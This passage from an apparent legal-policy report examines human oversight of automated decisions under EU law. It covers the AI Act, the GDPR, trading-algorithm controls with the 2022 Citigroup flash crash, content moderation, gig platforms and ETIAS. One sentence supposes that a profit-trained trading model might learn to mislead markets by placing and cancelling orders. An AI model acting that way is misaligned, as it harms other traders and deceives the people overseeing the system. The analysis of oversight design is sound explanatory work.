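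Suppose a lender buys a credit-scoring model with all the functions that Article 14 requires, and a trained team watches the refusal rate, checks a sample of cases every week and can stop the model at any time. The lender may well satisfy the AI Act. But because no one examines an individual application before the model refuses it, each refusal is still a solely automated decision, and the lender must also meet the conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR.

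A second lender has an experienced employee decide every application after reading the payslips and the score. She regularly overrides the score, so Article 22 probably does not apply. But the model is still a high-risk system, so its provider must design it for oversight. If the system cannot detect that it has begun to misread freelancers' incomes, the provider may be in breach even though the employee happens to catch the errors.

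The GDPR lets the applicant insist that a person review her case. The AI Act lets her complain to the market surveillance authority, and Article 86 gives her a right to an explanation, but she has no right to a human reviewer under the Act. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Cornelia Kutterer suggests that organisations can take cues from the GDPR when they plan their oversight. This is sensible because a reviewer needs authority and competence under both laws, but a company still has to check its compliance with each law separately.

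### Which fast systems does the Act cover?

Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive, so a system does not become high-risk just because it is fast or opaque. The Commission can add uses only through a formal procedure.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
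|---|---|---|
| Fraud check on an instant payment | No | Annex III has no category for it, and the credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection |
| Trading algorithm | No | Annex III does not mention trading |
| Auction for an advertisement | Usually not | Annex III mentions only targeted job advertisements |
| Instant credit score for an individual | Yes | Credit scoring is listed |
| Software that suspends drivers or allocates rides according to their behaviour | Yes | The employment category covers such decisions |
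| Control of traffic lights | Yes, for some operators | Safety components of critical infrastructure are listed |

The Annex III category for creditworthiness and credit scores makes an exception for systems "used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". Under the draft guidelines, the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. Such a system stays outside the category even if a lender later uses its output in a credit assessment. The exception does not cover software for detecting money laundering, but that software is high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. The categories for life and health insurance have no such exception, although a separate fraud detection tool would still fall outside them.

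This leaves a gap for people whom a model wrongly suspects of fraud. Article 14 protects an applicant if a lender refuses her a loan because of a low credit score. If the lender's fraud model instead mistakes her payslip for a forgery, she may lose the loan without that protection. She may still have rights under Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains no exception for fraud.

Annex III does not cover trading algorithms, regardless of their speed or potential losses. The draft guidelines also exclude systems that only set how much a client may borrow to buy securities, on the ground that this is not an essential service. Trading firms instead have supervisory duties under financial market law.

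Advertising auctions can be covered in one case, when they place job advertisements. Annex III includes AI for recruitment, "in particular to place targeted job advertisements", so a system designed to decide who sees a vacancy may be high-risk even if it decides within a tenth of a second. According to the European Commission's draft, a company that sells a general advertising system cannot avoid this by excluding recruitment in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use.

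The Act also covers AI in products that already need outside safety approval under certain EU laws, such as software for robot-assisted surgery (European Commission, *AI Act*).

### Safety components of critical infrastructure

Annex III covers safety components used in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Some of these systems have to act faster than an operator could. In its draft, the European Commission limits the category to systems that directly protect people or property from physical harm and whose user is an organisation that a member state has formally identified as critical. This excludes systems that only improve efficiency and those that only provide cybersecurity, even if they block attacks in real time.

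The AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider determines whether the system's purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. Software that serves only convenience, automation or better performance is not a safety component.

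The draft's examples for electricity grids are hard to reconcile. A system that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, such as shutdowns, but not if it detects them for an operator to check, because it then only enriches the operator's decision. A grid company could probably describe the same software either way.

### Does a human in the process change the classification?

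For most of Annex III, the draft classifies a system solely by its intended purpose, so human involvement "has no effect on the classification". A provider cannot take a credit-scoring system out of the high-risk category by requiring an employee to approve each result. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a decision falls outside Article 22 if an employee has real influence on the outcome.

Human involvement can indirectly affect whether a listed system counts as high-risk, through the exemptions in Article 6(3). A provider may exempt a system that performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of completed human work, detects deviations from earlier decision patterns, or prepares for a human assessment. Software that sorts university applications by degree level could qualify, but software that ranks the applicants or recommends a decision in a particular case could not. A listed system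 that profiles people is always high-risk, so most software that scores individuals cannot be exempted.

The draft also keeps providers from avoiding the rules by splitting a system into several modules. If the modules' combined output materially influences a decision about someone, they count as one system. This includes AI agents that work together. The Court of Justice had a similar concern about circumvention in SCHUFA.

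The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June. They had been due by 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). No final version appears to have followed by early December. Even the final guidelines will not bind courts, and they will only help companies work out which systems are high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, including Article 14.

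### The new dates

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 14 was due to apply to Annex III systems. It postponed the start date for those systems to 2 December 2027, and the start date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the preamble, the dates were moved because the technical standards and the national bodies that are to apply the Act had not been prepared on time.

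The exemption for older systems ends if their design changes significantly. The original Act's preamble equates this with a "substantial modification", which broadly means an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Routine monthly retraining of a credit model would therefore probably not end the exemption, but replacing it with a different kind of model might. Even without a design change, systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030, and the EU's own large databases for borders and policing must comply by the end of 2030.

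### The unfinished standard

Article 14 is too general for an engineer to build from, so the EU asked its standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the details. Companies do not have to follow these standards, but if they follow a harmonised standard, authorities presume that their system meets the requirements it covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why such standards are difficult to write for AI, whose behaviour can vary between runs and depends on its data.

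The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, lists only one published harmonised standard, which covers quality management.

The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* on 7 August 2026, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has sections on how quickly people must react, overloaded overseers, and testing for automation bias, which could make the Act's weak duty on that bias more demanding. Another section covers the "technical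 infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters evidently expect some high-risk systems to be too fast for a person to step in.

A system can still formally meet a standard without effective human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) warns that checklists are a straightforward way to show compliance but may not reduce the risks. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether operators press it in time requires a test with real operators.

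### Overseeing a system that acts in milliseconds

The Commission's examples of high-risk systems include one that monitors road traffic and adjusts the traffic lights. Suppose it makes a decision every 50 milliseconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to notice an alarm, understand it and press the stop button, the system will make 200 more decisions in that time.

Article 14 requires that high-risk systems be "effectively overseen" while they are in use, with measures proportionate to the context. It does not require a person to check every output, which would make compliance impossible for opaque high-speed systems. Where lawmakers wanted people to confirm each result, they wrote an explicit rule, as in the two-person check for biometric identification. They also listed safety components as high-risk without banning them, although some are useful only because they react faster than people.

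A stop button alone would not be enough either, because overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and nobody can disregard a signal change that has already happened. A more workable reading is that people must be able to react before serious harm develops. If the system gives one road too little green time, a queue may build over twenty minutes. An operator can notice this and switch the junction to a fixed timetable, so human oversight can be effective even though each decision took milliseconds.

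If the system gives two crossing roads a green light at the same time, cars may collide within seconds. Only an automatic safeguard can prevent this, such as a separate circuit that keeps both lights from being green together. The Act's preamble provides for safeguards of this kind. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from In Principle, describes them as built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

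People choose the circuit's limits, test it and decide when the system may restart, so it is part of system-level oversight. But one could object that it is not human oversight, because nobody judges the situation at the junction. The provider should therefore not count the circuit as proof that operators can control the system. The provider could test that control separately by introducing faults in a simulation and measuring how long operators take to respond. If they need forty seconds and the harm begins after five, the stop button does not make oversight effective for that fault.

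The provider also has to decide what happens after someone presses the stop button. Traffic lights can switch to flashing amber, and drivers know what to do. A system that helps stabilise a power grid may have no equally simple safe state, because switching it off could cut the supply to a hospital. The provider may therefore need to build a simpler controller that takes over when an operator stops the AI.

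## How are high-speed trading algorithms supervised?

Trading algorithms are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, but EU financial markets law has regulated them in detail since January 2018. Because nobody can approve each order, the law relies almost entirely on system-level oversight.

### What a trading algorithm does

Investors send orders to an exchange, for example to buy 200 shares at 50 euros or less, and the exchange's computer matches buyers with sellers. A trading algorithm decides at least part of an order, such as when to send it, at what price or for how many shares. Some algorithms split a pension fund's large sale into small pieces so that it doesn't push the price down. Others constantly offer to buy a share at 49.99 euros and sell it at 50.01, and earn the difference. When the market moves, they have to replace those offers before a faster trader accepts them at the outdated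 price, so firms pay for computers that react in microseconds. An algorithm that reacts in 100 microseconds could react a thousand times during a blink, which lasts about a tenth of a second.

The EU's financial markets directive, MiFID II, defines algorithmic trading as involving "limited or no human intervention". The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that a firm cannot avoid the rules on algorithmic trading by having a trader click to approve each order, because the computer has still determined the price or quantity. The rules do not cover software that only chooses which exchange receives an order, or only suggests an investment to a trader who then places the order without an algorithm.

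### Before and between trading days

Article 17 of MiFID II, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 17 Algorithmic trading*, requires firms to have "effective systems and risk controls". These must keep the trading systems resilient, limit what they can trade and prevent erroneous orders that could disrupt the market. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, the European Commission's *General organisational requirements* (2016), sets out the details.

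Under the delegated regulation, a person chosen by senior management must authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The firm must also record who made and who approved every material change, so it can trace a fault to particular people. The firm remains fully responsible for software it buys from others.

The firm has to test the algorithm in an environment separate from live trading. The tests must ensure that it does not behave in unintended ways and continues to work in a stressed market. Before deployment, the firm also limits the algorithm's orders and positions, the number of securities it may trade, and the number of exchanges it may trade on.

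The firm must assess its algorithms and controls once a year. Its risk managers write a report, which internal auditors check and senior management approves, and the firm must fix any deficiencies. It must also test its systems at twice the highest message volume of the past six months.

### A runaway algorithm

During trading, automatic controls check each order before it leaves the firm. A price collar blocks orders at unusual prices, and other limits cap the value and size of each order and the number of messages sent. An execution throttle disables the trading system after a strategy has been repeated a set number of times, until a designated employee turns it back on.

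If a firm wants to send an order that these controls have blocked, its risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The firm may override the block only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. This is a rare case in which the rules require a person to review an order before it takes effect.

The trader in charge of the algorithm and risk staff who do not report to that trader must both monitor trading in real time. Their systems must alert them within five seconds of a relevant event. If necessary, the firm can use its kill function to cancel all its outstanding orders at once.

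Suppose an algorithm is meant to buy 200 shares at 50 euros each, which costs 10,000 euros. After a faulty update, it stops recording its purchases and sends the same order again every millisecond. If sellers fill every order at that price, the firm will have sent 5,000 orders and spent 50 million euros after five seconds, when an alert has to appear. If the trader then needs ten seconds to understand the alert and use the kill function, the firm will have sent 15,000 orders and spent 150 million euros.

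This rate is realistic. In 2012, a faulty system at the American firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, about 1,500 per second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The table shows when different controls would stop the imaginary algorithm. The regulation leaves the settings to the firm, and these are only examples.

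| Control and setting | When it acts | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value of 1 million euros | Never, because each order is small | No limit |
| Execution throttle at 20 repetitions | After 20 milliseconds | 200,000 euros |
| Position limit of 2 million euros | After 200 milliseconds | 2 million euros |
| Limit of 500 messages per second | After half a second, but orders resume in the next second | 5 million euros, and again each second |
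| Alert and kill function | After 15 seconds | 150 million euros |

The throttle should therefore stop the algorithm first. A price collar would act only once the buying had pushed the price out of the permitted range. But a throttle set at 10,000 repetitions would act only after ten seconds, well after the alert. An algorithm that repeats itself thousands of times in normal trading may need a high limit, so the people who set the limit have to know the strategy well.

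The kill function cancels only unfilled orders, so the firm would still own the shares it had bought. Selling them too quickly could disrupt the market again. The regulation therefore also requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder, and to plan how to manage any remaining positions.

### When the exchange stops trading

Limits on individual firms do not help much if many firms' algorithms sell at the same time, each within its own limits. Article 48 of MiFID II therefore requires exchanges and other trading venues to be able to halt or restrict trading if a price moves sharply within a short period. After the 2022 energy crisis, lawmakers extended this duty to emergencies. In exceptional cases, a venue must also be able to cancel trades. If it fails to halt a disorderly market, the national authority can step in. *Algorithmic trading*, a summary of the rules,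 explains that venues must also be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems approach capacity.

A trading halt gives people time they don't have during normal trading. A firm can use it to look for a faulty algorithm, and investors can use it to reconsider their orders. But a halt also prevents people from selling when they urgently need to, so a venue should not trigger one for every ordinary price change.

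In April 2025, ESMA proposed a technical standard that would normally require trading venues to have two types of circuit breaker, a mechanism that halts or constrains trading. A dynamic circuit breaker typically compares the current price with that of a recent trade, while a static one compares it with a fixed reference such as the day's opening price. If a share fell by 1 percent a minute for ten minutes, a dynamic limit of 3 percent between trades might never be triggered, but a static limit of 8 percent would be. Some bond traders objected that large price movements are normal for bonds that rarely trade. Markets Media's *ESMA Delivers Rules on Single Volume Cap, SIs, Circuit Breakers* (2025) reported that the draft was published as part of a wider package.

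### The flash crash of 2 May 2022

The *Final Notice* (2024), a penalty decision by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a trader's error at Citigroup's London brokerage on a British public holiday. The trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth 58 million dollars, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about 7,700 dollars, so the software created a basket of 349 stocks worth 444 billion dollars.

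The trader checked the basket's value in a field that was not working properly. The field should have multiplied the number of units by the index price, but a data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus one and the field showed minus 58,000,000. The trader expected this figure for a sale of 58 million dollars.

At 08:56 a pop-up window displayed 711 warnings, of which only 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, but most concerned soft blocks, which, unlike hard blocks, a trader can override. The warning about the basket's total size did not include a figure, because the market data were missing. The trader overrode all the soft blocks without reading the whole list. The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders. A final window showed that about $196 billion remained, and the trader clicked "OK".

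The orders went to an algorithm designed to sell gradually over the rest of the day. Automatic controls rejected or suspended most of the orders, but the algorithm still sold 1.4 billion dollars' worth of shares. Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside Britain was just over 4 percent below its previous close. Stockholm's main index fell by as much as 8 percent in five minutes before recovering most of the loss, according to Bloomberg's *Five-Minute ‘Flash Crash’ in Nordic Equity Markets Jolts Europe*. Citigroup lost 48 million dollars.

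The algorithm ran slowly enough for people to stop it. The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about fourteen minutes after sending them. Nobody on the monitoring teams had warned the trader. Because of staff leave, a different desk was covering one team's work. That desk was calling colleagues and checking news services to find out why the market was falling, and it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders that arrived within six seconds.

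According to a decision by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, *Final Notice* (2024), another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the trading desk twenty minutes after the trader cancelled the orders, received no reply and followed up four hours later.

A simple automatic limit could have prevented the crash. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, set at 4 billion dollars by the time of the crash, but the London desk had none. London's hard block for each stock was 2 billion dollars, which the firm later cut to 250 million. Citigroup had also weakened a control that suspended trading in a stock when its price moved beyond a threshold. It raised that threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the crash.

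The PRA also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The PRA had repeatedly warned the firm about its trading controls since 2018, so one person's typing error was only part of the problem.

In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup's London firm about 27.8 million pounds and the PRA fined it 33.9 million pounds, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. The PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024). Britain had left the EU by then, but the German regulator BaFin also fined Citigroup's German company 12.975 million euros for lacking suitable limits and failing to prevent erroneous orders (BaFin's *Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG* (2024)). The German company had outsourced its monitoring to London but remained responsible for it, according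 to Markets Media's *German regulator fines Citi for fat finger trades* (2024).

### What ESMA now expects

A month after the crash, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said it showed the need to review trading halts (Jones (2022), in *LME launches reporting of OTC positions after nickel chaos*). In 2024, ESMA and the national authorities examined how firms check orders before sending them. They found that most firms had these controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

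ESMA's February 2026 briefing addresses several weaknesses that the crash exposed. Traders should not be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit. Overriding a soft block should require an active step, such as entering the order again. Firms should apply their limits to the whole order as well as to the pieces an algorithm splits it into, because otherwise a sale of 189 billion dollars could pass unnoticed in pieces of 1 million dollars. The briefing is not binding, but supervisors can use it when they inspect firms.

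Machine learning makes testing harder because a model can change after the firm has approved it. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to consider retesting whenever they retrain a model. It also warns that small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If retraining raised an algorithm's typical order size by 1 percent each night, the size would double in about 70 nights, although no single change would look important.

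Some firms use deep learning or generative AI to produce trading signals, which a conventional algorithm then turns into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the risks of these signals when they set their limits. It also expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, because compliance staff must have "at least a general understanding" of the algorithms. That wording supports requiring firms to explain how the system works, but hardly to give a reason for every order.

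Automatic limits are useful for opaque systems because they work without an explanation of the system's decisions. A price collar blocks an order at an absurd price even if no one knows why the model produced it. But a limit catches only the kinds of error its designers anticipated. A model trained to make a profit might learn to mislead other traders about demand by placing orders and then cancelling them. Each order could have a normal size and price. The delegated regulation requires firms to run separate software to detect market manipulation, but the software's alerts may not arrive until the next trading day.

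The European exchanges' federation, FESE, recommends a "human in the loop" for AI in trading strategies, to keep people in charge of final decisions (*High level principles on AI*, 2025). This is possible when people choose or approve a strategy, but not for individual orders sent every millisecond.

### What an investor cannot demand

These rules protect firms from ruinous losses and markets from disorder. Investors benefit too, usually without having to do anything. For example, a basket limit at Citigroup in London would have protected every shareholder in Stockholm on 2 May 2022.

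The rules offer much less to an individual who has already lost money. Suppose a Swedish saver owned shares worth 10,000 euros and had told her broker to sell if they fell by 5 percent. During the crash, the broker's software sold them for 9,300 euros, and ten minutes later they were worth 9,900. Neither Article 17 nor the delegated regulation gives her a right to an explanation, to human intervention or to contest the sale. Article 22 of the GDPR is unlikely to help her against Citigroup, because Citigroup's algorithm made no decision about her.

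An investor who lost money in the crash has no right under Article 48 of MiFID II to demand that the exchange cancel her trades, though it might do so in exceptional cases. The directive leaves compensation to national law, so she would probably have to show that a particular firm broke the rules and caused her loss. The regulators' detailed findings, which could help her do that, came out two years after the crash.

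## Where do other EU laws place the human reviewer?

The Swedish saver whose broker sold her shares during the flash crash could not ask anyone to review the sale. EU laws on online content, gig work and travel do provide for a human reviewer, but each does so at a different point in the process. The law on instant payments does not, so a bank's customer has to rely on the GDPR.

| Field | What software may do alone | When a person must act | Time limit |
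|---|---|---|---|
| Online posts | Remove or hide a post, suspend an account | After the user complains | No fixed number of days |
| Copyright filters | Block an upload that matches a protected work | After the uploader complains | No fixed number of days; one week in Germany |
| Instant payments | Send or refuse a payment | Only if the GDPR requires it, after a refusal | Ten seconds for the payment; normally one month for a GDPR request |
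| Gig work | Allocate jobs and set pay | Before the platform suspends or closes an account; on request for other decisions | Two weeks for a requested review |
| Travel authorisation | Approve an application that produces no match | Before any refusal | 12 hours for a first check, normally 96 hours in total |

### Online posts

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024. It lets a platform's software remove a post, make it harder to find or suspend an account before anyone has looked at the case. The platform must tell the user why it acted and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The smallest platforms are exempt.

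The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to involve staff once a user complains. Article 20(6), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, requires platforms to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not by automated means alone. The article's other paragraphs, set out in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, require the platform to give reasons for its answer and reverse a mistaken decision "without undue delay".

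The word "supervision" leaves some doubt about how much the staff must do. The safer reading is that someone must have a real influence on every decision on a complaint, because the ban on relying on automated means alone covers each one. Under that reading, a platform could not let software draft every answer and have an employee check only one in fifty.

Having people review every complaint would be a lot of work, but not impossible. The European Commission reported in early 2026 that users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' complaint systems since 2024, and that platforms had reversed about 30 percent of them. Over two years, that is roughly 226,000 complaints a day. At five minutes per complaint, reviewing them would take about 2,350 people a day working eight-hour shifts across all the platforms.

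Reviewing every removal in advance would take far more staff. In 2025 TikTok said that automation found and took down over 85 percent of the content it removed worldwide for breaking its rules. The 30 percent reversal rate does not measure how often software removes posts wrongly, because users mostly challenge the decisions they consider mistaken, and the rate leaves out wrongly removed posts whose authors never complained.

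Users can take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide. Its decision does not bind the platform. According to the Commission, these bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed.

Outsiders cannot easily check whether a person took part in answering a complaint. The European Parliament's 2026 parliamentary question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* asked the Commission how it enforces Article 20(6). The question cited a report that platforms made reporting illegal content complicated, and that proceedings often remained undecided for more than 90 or 180 days.

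The GDPR applies alongside the DSA. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X over a restriction on the account of the Dutch researcher Danny Mekić. X's software had wrongly linked one of his posts to child sexual abuse material and made his account harder to find. The court found that X had not explained the restriction properly under the DSA. It also treated the restriction as a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If other courts agree, a platform whose software seriously affects someone will need one of the GDPR's grounds for automating the decision, as well as a complaint system.

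### Copyright filters

The DSA allows platforms to use filters, while Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive leaves some platforms little choice but to use them. A large video platform is liable for unlicensed works its users upload unless, among other things, it makes "best efforts" to keep out works rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul this duty, arguing that it endangered freedom of expression.

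In *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19), decided in April 2022, the Court accepted that platforms with very many uploads can comply with the directive only by using automatic filters, and that checking content before publication restricts free expression. It nevertheless upheld the duty because the directive contains safeguards. Platforms may not use a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content, and they cannot be obliged to block content if they would have to assess for themselves whether it is lawful.

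Article 17(9) adds a complaint procedure in which a person must review decisions to block or remove an upload. The Court treated this procedure as an additional safeguard against the mistakes a filter still makes. A platform therefore cannot use the complaint procedure to justify a filter that blocks too much.

Suppose a student uploads a ten-minute film review that includes a twelve-second clip. The platform's filter can recognise the clip but cannot reliably tell a lawful quotation from an infringing copy. Germany's 2021 law presumes that some short, non-commercial excerpts are lawful. They may contain up to 15 seconds of film or sound, must use less than half of the work and must be combined with other content. The platform has to leave them online while it handles the rightholder's complaint, which an impartial person must decide within a week. A trusted rightholder can have an excerpt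 blocked sooner, but only after a person has examined it.

YouTube's Content ID system made about 2.2 billion copyright claims worldwide in 2024, over 99 percent of them automatically. Most claims let the rightholder collect the video's advertising income and do not block anything. Uploaders disputed fewer than one claim in a hundred and won most of those disputes. Even half a percent would be 11 million disputes a year. YouTube sends each dispute, without reviewing it first, to the company that made the claim, which has 30 days to respond.

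### Instant payments

Under the instant payments regulation, the customer is the one who can stop a payment. Since October 2025, euro-area banks have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the customer of a mismatch before she authorises a transfer. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area must do the same in 2027. The ten-second limit for completing the transfer has not started when she sees the warning, so she can take as long as she likes to check with the payee. She can also set a maximum amount for her instant transfers.

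The name check catches typing errors and some false identities. It does not catch a fraudster who persuades the customer to pay an account in the fraudster's own name, so the bank still relies on its fraud model for such cases. The regulation does not require an employee to review a refusal, either during the ten seconds or afterwards.

Even an accurate model refuses many honest payments, because fraud is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million transfers are fraudulent. If the model catches 80 of these and wrongly refuses one honest transfer in a thousand, the bank refuses about 1,080 transfers, of which about 1,000 are honest. The bank may accept this because a refused customer can often try again, whereas a victim of fraud may never recover the money. But a refusal can also cause a serious loss, as it did for the Portuguese customer who lost the flat.

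The proposed payment services regulation will become law if Parliament approves the Council's text without changes, and will apply after a transition period. It would not require an employee to review a payment within the ten seconds allowed for an instant transfer either. Under the political agreement of November 2025, banks would also have to cover customers' losses if they lacked adequate fraud prevention, which would give them another reason to refuse payments when in doubt.

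### Gig work

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, reserves the most serious decisions for humans. Under Article 10(5), "a human being" must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and any other decision "of equivalent detriment". The rule also protects self-employed workers. A company in the position of Uber or Ola could still use software to flag a driver for fraud, but could not let the software block the account and offer an appeal later.

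Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule has no exceptions for contracts or consent. It has none for emergencies either. If a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, an employee has to decide whether to block the driver, so the platform needs staff on duty at night. The decision takes minutes, and it is reasonable to expect this of a platform that takes bookings at that hour.

The Platform Work Directive does not say how carefully the person who decides on a suspension must examine the case. Employees who oversee a platform's automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems' decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so. These requirements do not expressly extend to the person who decides on a suspension. A court would probably still refuse to accept a routine click as a human decision, as under the GDPR.

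It may also be unclear which decisions are as harmful as a suspension. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) notes that a Bologna court ruled against Deliveroo in 2020 because its system cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they were sick or on strike. A rider who lost almost all her shifts this way could argue that a person should have made the decision, but her case would be weaker if she had lost only one popular evening shift.

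Software may make the less serious decisions alone, including which driver gets a ride and how much the ride pays. If such a decision significantly affects a worker, Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives her the right to an explanation, a contact person to discuss it with, and a review. The platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. For suspensions, refused payments and similar decisions, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

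The deadline for correcting a decision can pass before the deadline for reviewing it. If a decision infringes a worker's rights, the platform must rectify it within two weeks of adopting it, but the platform has two weeks from the worker's request to answer a request for review. Suppose it wrongly suspends a rider on 1 March and she requests a review on 12 March. It must correct the suspension by 15 March but has until 26 March to answer her. If it can no longer rectify the decision, it must compensate her.

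Article 11 does not apply to "business users". This term comes from an earlier EU regulation and covers self-employed people who offer services to consumers through an online intermediary. Platforms may rely on this exclusion against some freelancers. The exclusion is less likely to cover Uber drivers, because the Court of Justice classified Uber's service in 2017 as a transport service, not merely an online intermediary service. Article 10(5) has no such exclusion.

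At least every two years, platforms must also work with workers' representatives to evaluate how their systems' individual decisions affect workers. If they find a high risk of discrimination, they must change the system or stop using it where appropriate. Data protection authorities enforce these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

Platform workers who are suspended and later cleared have usually lost income in the meantime, which is one reason to require human review before a suspension. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and that nearly half of those were later cleared. These figures are self-reported and come from another legal system.

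Most workers in the EU cannot rely on the Platform Work Directive yet. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, counted three countries, without Lithuania, and found that eight had not published a draft. One of the eight was Germany, where the upper house of parliament had asked the government on 25 September for a bill (Eurofound, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, 2026).

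On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour laws.

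A directive does not by itself bind private companies, so a rider in Berlin cannot use Article 10(5) directly against a platform. German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the rider might be able to claim damages from the state. Otherwise she can rely only on Article 22 of the GDPR, which has exceptions.

### Travel authorisation

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will decide whether people who don't need a visa, such as Americans and Britons, may travel to most EU countries for a short stay. In August 2026 the EU postponed its launch indefinitely (Euronews, *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026). Corry attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers at the border (*European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, 2026). In mid-October ETIAS still had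 no launch date and its application portal was closed (Corry, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*, 2026). Rowland considered a 2026 launch unlikely (*ETIAS*, 2026).

*Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets out the procedure for ETIAS travel authorisations. Software compares each application with police and migration databases, a watchlist and a set of risk indicators. If nothing matches, it issues the authorisation without human involvement. If something matches, staff at the ETIAS Central Unit have 12 hours to check whether the match concerns the applicant. If the match is false and there are no others, the system approves the application automatically.

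The remaining cases go to officials in a member state. According to immigrazione.it's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 establishing a European travel information and authorisation system* (2025), most applicants should have an answer within minutes and the others within 96 hours, or longer if the officials need more documents or an interview. If the officials have to consult another country, it has 60 hours to reply, and its silence counts as a favourable opinion.

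How much these officials can decide depends on the match. Under Article 26 of the EU regulation, they must refuse an applicant who is under an entry ban or whose passport is listed as stolen in the main European police database. They can check that the match is correct, but they cannot make an exception for a traveller with a good reason for the trip. For most other matches, they assess the risk themselves.

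The rule is strictest for the risk indicators, which combine characteristics such as age range, nationality, city of residence and occupation. Suppose the indicators flag waiters in their twenties from a certain city because many of them have overstayed. An official may not refuse a waiter just because he matches that profile. She must assess him individually and record her reasons, so that he can challenge a refusal on appeal. The Court of Justice requires a similar individual review when software flags air passengers. Even if all the flagged waiters are eventually approved, they will have waited longer than other travellers because of their profile.

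*Regulation (EU) 2021/1152 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) changed the conditions under which ETIAS consults other databases, and lawmakers could amend the system again before it starts.

### Three ways to divide the work

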